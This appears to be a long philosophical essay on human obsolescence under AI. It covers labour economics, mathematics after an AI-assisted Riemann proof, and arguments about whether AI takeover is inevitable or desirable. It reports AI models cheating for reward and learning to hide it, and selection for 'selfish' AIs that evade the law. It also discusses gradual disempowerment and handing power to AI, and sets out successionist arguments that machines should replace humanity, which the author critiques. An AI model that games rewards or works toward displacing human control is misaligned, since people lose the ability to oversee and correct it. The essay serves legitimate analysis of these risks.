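Optimists have two decent replies. The first is that machine-hours may stay expensive, because chips and electricity are limited and people may want far more thinking done as it gets cheaper. The second is that cheap machines make cheap goods, so $40 might buy more than $400 does today. The second reply works for anything machines can make in bulk, but less well for food and housing, because these compete for land and energy with data centres and factories, which may be able to pay more.

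So anyone forecasting mass redundancy has to consider the price of machine thinking as well as its quality. The early figures favour machines on price. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests of research judgement, a run with the AI in charge cost about a thirtieth as much as one with a human expert.

### What happened to the horses

People who expect the worst often compare human workers to horses. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses in Britain peaked at about 3.25 million in 1901, long after the railways arrived. Trains had replaced horses on long journeys but created more short ones between the station and the door. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to less than two million by 1924. Clark observes that the horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for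 their feed.

The doctor has this problem at $4 a day. The example of horses is also a warning against the common historical argument that machines have always created more work than they destroyed. An observer in 1900 could have made the same argument about work for horses, with decades of evidence.

After horses lost their work, their population fell because owners stopped breeding animals they had no use for, but no employer decides how many people are born. Unlike horses, people also own land, houses and shares, and they can vote to tax those who own more. If machines produce plenty and people own the machines, people can live well without earning a wage, as many pensioners do now. The horse analogy may therefore be right about wages but wrong about living standards. Most people own little apart from their ability to work, though, so a great deal would depend on politics and on whether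 competition lets people keep control of the machines at all.

More fundamentally, a carriage horse served its owner's purposes, which a car could serve instead, whereas human doctors and machines both serve the purposes of people. A patient who no longer needs a human doctor has not become obsolete, because the clinic exists to treat patients. To call humanity as a whole obsolete, one has to assume that machines have purposes of their own.

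### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and share in its wealth. Human labour is then obsolete, and people enter a condition he calls "post-instrumentality", in which nobody needs human effort for anything.

Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do people's jobs, but people can still do plenty for themselves. Bostrom thinks they could fill their lives with art, sport, conversation and learning if schools prepared them for leisure. Under deep redundancy, the reasons for doing those things also weaken, because people can get even purely personal benefits without effort. Someone who exercises to stay fit could have tiny robots condition the body overnight, and someone who studies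 to learn Italian could have an AI edit the language into the brain.

Bostrom is fairly cheerful about this. He expects such lives to contain enormous pleasure and beauty, and he suggests that AI could give people demanding challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. He also responds to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces some, which a person whose efforts are all redundant does not do. Bostrom replies that someone can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and asks why that isn't enough. Hammerton finds the suggestion plausible but undefended, and complains that Bostrom never says how much pleasure would make up for how much lost meaning.

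The brain-editing example shows only that studying Italian could become redundant. The person with the edited brain still speaks Italian by thinking in it, and that understanding isn't redundant, because having it was the purpose. Deep redundancy also doesn't apply when the purpose requires a particular person. If a daughter wants her father to write the speech for her wedding, a better speech from a machine doesn't give her what she asked for.

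The Irish philosopher John Danaher opens *Automation and Utopia* (2019) by declaring human obsolescence imminent. He means that people will stop being useful, not that they will die out. In his account, humans came to dominate the planet by outthinking their competitors, or occupying the "cognitive niche", and machines are now pushing them out of that niche. Danaher welcomes the loss of jobs because he thinks paid work is bad for most people and getting worse. He worries more about the rest of life, because if machines cure the diseases and make the discoveries, what people do will no longer be connected to the good things that happen in the world.

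Danaher considers two responses. People could merge with their technology and fight to stay in the niche, or they could leave it and devote themselves to games. Games here include crafts and other pursuits whose goals nobody needs to reach. Danaher prefers the games. He relies on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Golfers, for example, use clubs to get the ball into the hole when they could carry it there.

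Games can supply skill, friendship and absorption, which is a lot, but they do not restore the connection Danaher was worried about. A retired surgeon may enjoy golf and still miss saving people. Optimists and pessimists about redundancy disagree mainly about how much that loss matters, and people in two occupations have already begun to find out.

### Chess

Chess players have lived with superior machines since Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. For some years afterwards, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, which led people to predict that such partnerships would last. The engines kept improving, and a human partner now adds little or nothing. Yet the game has flourished. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 100 million members in 2022. Professionals study with engines, and tournament officials search players for hidden devices to prevent them from using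 engines during games.

Human thought is thus obsolete for finding the best move, yet people think about chess more than ever. This is easy for them because they never wanted the moves for anything outside the game. Professionals depend for their living on spectators who would rather watch two fallible people than two engines, and the number of spectators is limited. Chess is good evidence that an activity can continue after its product stops being useful, but not that it can still support the people who used to sell that product.

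Richard Borcherds, a British mathematician who won the Fields Medal, expects mathematics to follow the same course as chess. According to Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*, he admits that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does, and points out that people still play and enjoy chess. The Princeton mathematician Peter Sarnak, who was a semi-professional chess player before he took up mathematics, doubts the comparison because chess is a finite game with rules that people invented. Arithmetic is infinite and nobody chose its rules, so people who study it learn about more than a game.

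### Mathematics after the Riemann proof

Mathematical results also matter to people who never enjoyed doing mathematics. A good example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, assumed a generalised version of it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of both versions that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The results that depended on the assumption became theorems, whether or not anybody understood why they were true.

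Alpöge's account, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives a fair idea of who did what. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge got two new ideas working together in a simplified setting, then steered towards the full problem, where a long chain of transformations might replace the missing technique. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and much else. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits in a footnote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

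The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The AI also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge thought too unreadable to publish. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that develop and use Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result a day later. Several independent programs had checked the logic, but a proof checker can't confirm that the statement being proved means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in number theory had to vet that, and they had done so in advance, while building Mathlib. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records tests that Sutherland ran at MIT with Claude's help.

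Nobody yet knew why the theorem was true, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked at the time. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) lists what people did about that over the next ten days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein at Waterloo directed several AI models in writing a 265-page exposition, and Jimmie Adriazola at Arizona State produced a 73-page account that marks the steps still taken on trust. About ninety people and their coding agents also examined a rival 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and one step that amounted to assuming the hypothesis itself.

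AI did much of the drafting and cross-checking in every project on McBurnett's list, which is evidence against the idea that machines will discover things and people will explain them. People chose what was worth doing, directed the work and read the results. Live Science's opinion piece *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* predicts that this kind of judgement will become the scarce resource. The 2026 tests of research taste give that some support, because they found a gap between models and experienced researchers. But the gap may well close, and a profession that relies on it to justify its future could need a new argument every year.

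In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2026), another Fields medallist, assumed that machines would soon handle a reasonable share of research and asked what mathematicians had wanted from it. They wanted to solve open problems, but also to build theories, train students and understand the world. Solving problems used to be a convenient measure of all this, because a person who solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique that others then learned, but an AI can now produce the solution without these other benefits.

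Tao thinks that after someone finds a proof, others still have to verify it, write it up clearly, absorb it into their own work and finally give it a settled place in the textbooks. He expects machines to produce proofs faster than people can do any of this, and he wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for digesting what others, or machines, have found. He even suggests that nobody should publish a result without being able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it, a standard by which the Riemann proof was still incomplete when Lean's community certified it.

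Tao quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether they help people to think more clearly about mathematics. The date partly answers a sceptic's suspicion that mathematicians began to prize understanding above all else only when they lost their lead in proving things. But the profession has not rewarded its members by Thurston's measure, and has never had to justify all their salaries by it. *From Solving to "Digesting"*, a Nautilus article by a mathematician of 45 years' standing, concedes that for a century proof brought more prestige than understanding.

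### "A machine that proves for me"

Even if a theorem is true, people outside the profession may have reason to care whether mathematicians understand its proof. One reason is that people cannot stay in charge of machines they do not understand. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) argues that an educated society matters more as AI grows more powerful, if humans are to keep control of their destiny. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) likewise says that people need mathematics to make sure that what AI produces fits their goals. Better machines do not remove this need for understanding and may increase it.

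Alexander Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, gives a grander version of this answer in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Gamburd was writing in September, two months before the Riemann proof. OpenAI had just announced that some ten thousand AI agents had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. Their proof took up 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, and as far as Gamburd could discover, no human had read it through.

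Gamburd bases his essay on Immanuel Kant's definition of enlightenment as the courage to use one's own understanding. Kant mocked people who have a book to understand for them, a pastor to be their conscience and a doctor to choose their diet. Gamburd adds "a machine that proves for me". He chose mathematics as the test because it had always been the clearest case of knowledge that needs no authority. Anyone with enough patience could follow a proof in Euclid and see for themselves why it was true. A certificate from Lean makes it certain that a statement is true but doesn't show anyone why. A community that accepts certified statements no one understands takes them on the word of whoever certified them, much as medieval believers accepted articles of faith.

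Mathematicians have always relied on results they never checked, but Gamburd distinguishes this from relying on a proof no one can read. He compares the usual trust to a promissory note, because any mathematician who doubts a result can work through its proof and be convinced, which is impossible if the proof is unreadable. He accepts machines that help find a proof, as long as some human comes to understand it and can explain it to others.

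Events since then have partly supported Gamburd. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the Riemann proof when no one could say why it worked, and within ten days a company was extending its method. But others were already translating the certificate into a form people could read, with AI doing most of the work. Gaps remain, so it is too early to say whether people can understand the whole argument. Gamburd's milder claim, that machines have made understanding optional, has held up better than his darkest one, that they have made it unavailable.

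De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be shareable and give people insight, so the machine's output is not really a proof and mathematics is not under threat. Their argument defends little beyond a definition of "proof". Anyone who needed the Riemann hypothesis only as a step towards another result can now use it, even though it came without insight. Human proof-finding was redundant for that purpose, at least from the point where Claude got ahead of Alpöge.

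Part of the pleasure of the activity is also at risk. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Arpan Sadhukhan says he can enjoy discovering an idea that others already know, but is happier still when the idea seems new and he might have added to what people know. The first pleasure is like a chess player's and looks safe. The second depends on the result being needed, so a faster machine can take it away. Sadhukhan describes from experience Danaher's worry about the link between effort and results.

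The feeling of being made obsolete is common among mathematicians. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, the French Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found 16 problems from his own area among them. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said, according to Mint. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* describes a poll of 268 early-career mathematicians that month, in which about 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in the field since mid-July and 9% thought they had become more likely to. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and joined OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians now do (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). The same reporter interviewed more than twenty mathematicians in the summer, before the October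 release, and found many of them hopeful about their own work.

### Promethean shame

The philosopher Günther Anders thought people could feel obsolete even if machines had taken nothing from them. Anders, a Jewish refugee from Nazi Germany who had worked in factories in Los Angeles, published the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (roughly, "The Obsolescence of Man") in 1956. Its first essay starts from a 1942 diary entry about visiting an exhibition of new technology with a friend he calls T. As soon as the machines started up, T. fell silent, lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed of how clumsy they were compared with the machines.

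Anders called this Promethean shame, after the Titan who stole fire for humans. In his view, T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made. Engineers design a machine for its task and can improve it in later models, and a failed light bulb can be replaced with an identical one. A human body comes from the accidents of birth, and each person has only one and is unique. Anders thought that people who see themselves this way come to regard their bodies as faulty equipment that holds the machines back. They then try to adapt to what the machines require, which he regarded as a surrender.

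Anders argued that T. could feel ashamed before machines, rather than proud that humans had built them, because hardly anyone who stands in front of a machine has built it. Most people meet the products of industry as finished things they had no part in making, so they have no reason to be proud of them.

Anders's explanation competes with the economic one. If people feel obsolete because machines have made them redundant, the feeling should follow the loss of work. Anders would expect it wherever people judge themselves by the machine's virtues, such as speed, precision and replaceability, even if their jobs are safe. Chess gives him some support. Players lost decisively to machines and mostly carried on without embarrassment, because they kept measuring themselves against other players. Borcherds, too, can say a machine outdoes him without sounding ashamed.

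But shame is not all that people have felt in 2026. Duminil-Copin was grieving for a field, and his remark shows no contempt for his own mind. Anders's argument also doesn't affect whether the forecast is true. He may be right that it is foolish to feel worth less because a machine proves theorems faster, but a student who never felt that way can still leave mathematics because no department has a job to offer.

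## Whether a machine takeover is inevitable

Machines can put every mathematician out of work without taking control of anything. The claim that succession will happen, meaning that control of the future will pass from people to machines, therefore needs a further argument. People who welcome succession and people who dread it use much the same arguments. Many of them call it inevitable, which is a stronger claim than calling it likely. Someone who puts the chance of succession at 90% but thinks a treaty could cut it to 20% considers it likely but not inevitable.

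### Butler's machines

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and developing far faster than any plant or animal. People kept and improved the machines they found useful, and this selection played the role that natural selection played for animals. He thought humans were building their own successors, and that it was only a question of time before machines held "the real supremacy over the world". He expected that people would then live much as horses and dogs did in his day, probably in greater comfort than before.

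Butler admitted that machines could not breed, and he expected them to be kind masters because they would need people to build and repair them. He returned to machine reproduction in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machines and translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. Its author argues that machines can have a reproductive system even though they need engineers to reproduce, just as red clover has one even though it needs the bumblebee.

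It is hard to tell how much of this Butler believed. He wrote a second newspaper article from a different point of view, which became the novel's rival theory that machines are extra human limbs. Taken literally, his argument from rapid improvement shows that machines may become very capable, but not that they will rule. Later versions have had to fill this gap, and Butler tried to do so by pointing to human dependence on machines. His letter calls for people to destroy every machine immediately, and adds that if this is impossible, they are slaves already. But people also depend on crops, and they still decide which ones to plant. The inhabitants of Erewhon did give up their machines, although the civil war over it is supposed to have halved the population.

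### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton gave a more compact argument in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025).

1. No government or organisation controls humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

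Sutton concluded that AI or humans augmented by AI will inevitably succeed today's humans, and that this could turn out well or badly. Patel, a podcaster, agreed with all four steps of his argument.

The conclusion covers much more than a machine takeover. Sutton's prediction would come true if people with brain implants ran the world in 2200, although many of us would say humans were still in charge.

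The first step is true, but stopping one technology takes much less than a world government. In 1987 governments that agreed on little else began to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country has since joined the treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today.

An agreement also has to last, which gives Sutton a better argument than the lack of a world government. If a ban on superintelligence has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 37% chance of surviving a century and will almost certainly fail eventually. But the annual risk need not stay the same. If inspectors improve and the risk halves every ten years, the ban has about an 82% chance of lasting forever. The argument therefore works only if the risk does not fall quickly, and Sutton gives no reason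 to think it won't.

Sutton's second step is ambiguous. If it means that researchers will manage to build intelligence, it supports his conclusion, but then understanding is unnecessary, since companies already build powerful systems they understand poorly. If it means that researchers will understand intelligence, it counts somewhat against a takeover. Sutton says in the interview that people will be able to change designed minds because they will know how those minds work, and people who can do that have a better chance of staying in charge.

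As for the third step, machines have already proved theorems that people had failed to prove for more than a century, so human ability is not an upper limit. Developers can choose whether to continue, though, and Sutton expects them to do so because of the lack of coordination in step 1.

The remaining claim is that power goes to the most intelligent. The best evidence for it is that people dominate animals far stronger and faster than themselves. The pattern is much weaker within human societies. For example, politicians decided where to drop the atomic bomb that brilliant physicists had designed. A defender of Sutton can reply that the physicists were only slightly cleverer than the politicians, whereas a superintelligence might surpass both groups by as much as they surpassed gorillas.

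I find that reply persuasive about ability, but ability has to serve somebody's goals. A brilliant machine that does what its owner wants makes the owner powerful. Machines would gain power of their own only if they pursued aims that people did not intend, or if people handed them the decisions.

### Natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will produce machines with unwanted aims even if nobody designs them that way. Natural selection acts on any population, with or without genes, that meets three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, each generation resembles the one before, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies adapt them to different jobs, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

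Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks the systems that spread fastest will be "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of people, whether or not they intend it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build cleverer AIs that they understand less well. Hendrycks also imagines one company instructing its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's system has more options, so it will tend to do better. Firms and countries that refuse to delegate to such systems will lose to those that delegate.

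He supports the argument with the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how selfish a system is, w is how many successors it has, and the bars mark averages. The covariance is positive if the more selfish systems tend to have more successors. The last term covers changes between a system and its successors, such as when developers retrain a new version to be more honest. The equation holds for every population, including one whose animals are becoming gentler, so it does not determine whether selfishness will rise or fall.

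Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of honest and dishonest AIs, and each honest one leaves ten exact copies while each dishonest one leaves eleven. After 24 generations, about 91% of the population is dishonest. If fines and lost customers reduce the dishonest ones to nine copies each, the figure is about 7%. Hendrycks is right that AIs with a slight advantage can soon take over a population, particularly when a generation lasts minutes instead of decades, but laws and buyers can determine which kind has the advantage.

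Dog breeders have selected animals for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendly to people. Butler saw that people breed machines in much the same way. Hendrycks replies that an AI can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful, and that people lose much of their influence over which AIs spread once AIs develop new ones. Some evidence supports the first point. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

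Even so, Hendrycks does not call the outcome inevitable. He writes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection, and he proposes safeguards such as limits on what AI agents may do and institutions that reward cooperation.

### Losing control a little at a time

Machines could also end up in control without being selfish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Someone in a rich town can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer can pay because the customer works too. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century.

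People influence these institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this unintentional influence disappears as AI takes over the work. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them will use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. A firm that insists on close human supervision becomes slower than its competitors, so each manager has good reason to give up a little more control.

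In the milder outcome, people stay rich but no longer control the economy, which is mostly devoted to projects that mean nothing to them. In the worse outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy.

States that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of the political claim. Many are dictatorships, and political scientists have argued that rulers who don't need taxes can more easily ignore what their subjects want. But Norway was already a democracy when it found its large oilfields in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. The comparison is imperfect, because even an oil state needs human soldiers, police and officials, while a state run by capable AI might need none.

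The argument also implies that people have more leverage now than they will later. A general strike is a serious threat only while employers need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues do not think people will necessarily notice in time and coordinate, and they stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The lack of a plan is a good reason to be alarmed, but it is weaker evidence that nobody will ever find one, since few people had looked by 2025.

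### The dispute over handover

In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about "handoverism", the view that humans should deliberately put AIs in charge. *Against Against Handover* (Scott Alexander, 2026) defended versions of it and distinguished it from successionism. Successionists would let machines override human interests, whereas handoverists think that putting well-designed machines in control may be the best way to serve those interests.

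Alexander argues that a would-be dictator today needs workers to keep the economy going and soldiers to obey orders, and both may refuse. If AI replaces them, whoever commands the military AIs can seize power at any time. Splitting the command among several officials does not help much, because they can conspire. Alexander concludes that AI soldiers would have to be loyal to democracy and not to any person or group, so the government would ultimately depend on what machines value. If he is right, replacing human soldiers means either handing power to machines in some form or living with a constant danger of dictatorship. This does not make a takeover inevitable, because a country might keep human soldiers in command, although it could then lose a war to a country that does not.

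In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He said he would prefer a different outcome, but that people could no longer stop superintelligence and he saw no other option once it arrived. Teslo takes such people seriously because they are close to the technology, but she doesn't think this makes them good at predicting its effects on society. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and rejects the outcome as firmly as Teslo does, calls the expectation "the silent consensus" because people in the industry mostly assume it without saying so.

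Rival companies then took up the subject. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI and urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. On November 25, the news site Axios reported on a view said to be common inside Anthropic. According to the summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees close to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic disputed the account.

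Amodei called the suggestion that he favoured this "absurd". CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* gives his reasons. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he thinks is wrong even when it is efficient, and distinguished letting AI do large tasks from letting it govern. He also dismissed his rivals' talk of human agency as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

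Amodei has defended democratic control for years, and I see no reason to doubt his sincerity. But his denial concerns what ought to happen, and his company could still help to bring about the opposite. Kulveit and colleagues also expect his distinction between tasks and government to break down. If AI drafts a budget that no minister can check, the minister still signs it, but the AI has made most of the decisions.

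Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks most company leaders know that people do not want a handover to AI, but have no better plan. The only better one he knows of is not to build superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants trustworthy AIs to monitor other AIs and stay ahead of them. Barak thinks this would fail on the present path because AI is improving too fast, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak does not know how to set or enforce a speed limit.

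Mowshowitz thinks a handover is close to inevitable only if people build superintelligence, and he thinks they could decide not to. For him, the forecast therefore depends mainly on Sutton's third step.

### Refusing a technology

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that forecasts like these suffer from technological determinism. In its strong form, this is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. The weaker form accepts that society also influences technology, but still treats technical momentum as the main force. Jedlička complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the strikes, protests and political conflicts that a real loss of power would provoke. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology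 opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

People have sometimes refrained from pursuing a technology or paused work on it. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many governments banned the cloning of human babies, and no one is known to have cloned one, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they later resumed them under safety rules.

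Campaigners have had less success with AI. Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, recalls a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, or, failing that, a government moratorium. About 30,000 people signed it, but the companies did not pause. Stock lists slowing AI down among the precautions that "will obviously never happen". One failed request is weak evidence for such certainty, though. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, but a law can bind all the companies in a country at once.

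Later campaigns have asked for more than a six-month pause. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed a letter urging a ban on superintelligence (Urdiales Antelo, 2025, *Tech Titans Unite to Halt AI Superintelligence Development*). In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centres, and he and other members of Congress have called for a ban on superintelligence. Congress has passed neither measure.

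A determinist can reply that cloning is a poor comparison, because no country grows rich or wins a war by cloning babies. The temptation to cheat is much greater when a technology brings power. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) similarly argues that Sanders's moratorium would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. Even the pause that the 2023 letter requested would have lasted only six months.

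This reply is strong, but it depends on what governments believe. If two countries each think they could control their own superintelligence, each has reason to race, whatever the other does. If both think a superintelligence would escape and ruin its makers along with everyone else, neither has reason to build one first, and an agreement becomes much easier to keep. Inspectors could also look for the enormous data centres needed to train the strongest models, though more efficient training methods could make this harder over time.

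Believing that a takeover is inevitable can also help cause it. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. The AI company employee who told Teslo that people cannot stop superintelligence is helping to build it. He is probably right that his own resignation would change little, but thousands of others can reason the same way, and superintelligence is hard to stop in large part because of their work.

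Christiano takes the danger of an AI takeover very seriously but does not think it is inevitable. He puts the chance at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he wants them to slow down now because he thinks careful policy could lower the odds. His estimate covers only a takeover by machines out of human control, so it does not rule out Sutton's slower succession over centuries. A determinist who sets no deadline can accept any number of pauses and still expect succession eventually. But a fifty-year delay would give researchers time to learn how to control such machines, and Sutton's fourth step is much less certain if they succeed.

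## Whether machines ought to take humanity's place

Delaying succession is worthwhile only if succession would be bad. Successionists think it would be good, even if humans then died out. Their argument usually has four steps.

1. What makes a world good is something that minds have or produce, such as happiness, understanding or complexity. It makes no difference what species the mind belongs to.
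2. Machines could have far more of it than humans ever will.
3. A future that belongs to machines could therefore be better than one that belongs to humans.
4. People should welcome the better future and help to bring it about.

The premises are more reasonable than the conclusion sounds. Most people already accept something like step 1, since hardly anyone would think it fine to torture a kind and clever alien because it lacked human DNA. Step 2 is plausible if machines can have minds at all, since engineers can copy software a million times and keep improving it.

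The later steps are weaker. A future of machines could be better than ours, but it could also be much worse. Step 4 also compares a future of only machines with a future of only humans, and leaves out a future with both. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if humans kept one of them, the machines would give up about a hundred-billionth of the galaxy. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value therefore has very little reason to want humans gone. They might still want humans not to run the other stars, which is a much less alarming view, although the people around the one star would depend on everyone else's goodwill.

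Successionists also disagree about why machines deserve the future. Some think of them as our children, some as the next stage of cosmic evolution, and some as better beings than we are.

### Machines as children

Moravec opened *Mind Children* by comparing intelligent machines to humanity's children. He expected them to work for people for a while, then seek their own fortunes while their aged parents "silently fade away". He thought very little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about people, perhaps even the detailed workings of individual minds.

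Comparing machines to descendants does answer the objection that replacing humans with machines would be a takeover. Everyone alive today will be dead in 150 years and other people will be running the world, but nobody calls that a takeover. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that much of the fear of AI is a fear of descendants with strange values, and that biological descendants would become strange too. A medieval bishop, for example, would not think his values had prevailed in modern Amsterdam.

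But parents aren't pleased with their children no matter how they turn out. When Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring, Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be right to worry if they learned the next generation would be Nazis. Parents also die because their bodies wear out, not to make room for their children. Moravec's machines would replace people who could otherwise have had human descendants for millions of years. So the analogy gives people a reason to care how the machines turn out, but little reason to let the machines replace them.

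### Machines as the next step of cosmic evolution

In the same interview, Sutton described the history of the universe as a series of great stages: dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. He thinks people should be proud of starting this last transition.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, makes a similar argument but draws more on physics. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and accelerationism, which is most associated with the British philosopher Nick Land. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded e/acc in 2022. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he describes it as a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and has written that e/acc "has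 no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning bodies made of living cells.

Roughly, when energy flows through matter, the matter tends to form structures that capture and disperse the energy well. Living things are structures of that kind, and civilisations capture more energy than bacteria do. Verdon infers that the universe favours bigger and smarter civilisations, and therefore that people who build AI quickly are acting in line with that tendency.

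Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that the result is good. A forest fire disperses energy much faster than a forest does. Smallpox was a great evolutionary success until doctors wiped it out, and nobody thinks that success was a reason to spare it. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender and the grandfather of the Julian Huxley who named transhumanism, argued in an 1893 lecture that ethical progress depends on combating the cosmic process, not on imitating it.

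It is also odd to help the universe do what it was going to do anyway. Verdon's support matters only if smarter civilisations are not inevitable, and in that case people are choosing them and should be able to say why. Sutton admits that succession could turn out badly, which implies that being the next stage is not enough to make something good.

A defender could make the weaker claim that the trend deserves some trust because it has already produced minds, which are precious. But that argument rests on the value of minds, so the cosmic history adds nothing to it.

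### Machines as worthier beings

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market-research business, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. His case rests on the value of consciousness. At a symposium in New York, Vox reports, he called it a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humans carry that flame now, but he thinks that if a machine could carry it much further, and feel kinds of bliss no human could imagine, we should consider letting it. He mocked the alternative as tying our moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" (presumably meaning 23 pairs).

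In his essays he asks that a successor be conscious and that it keep developing new powers of every kind, which he calls "potentia".

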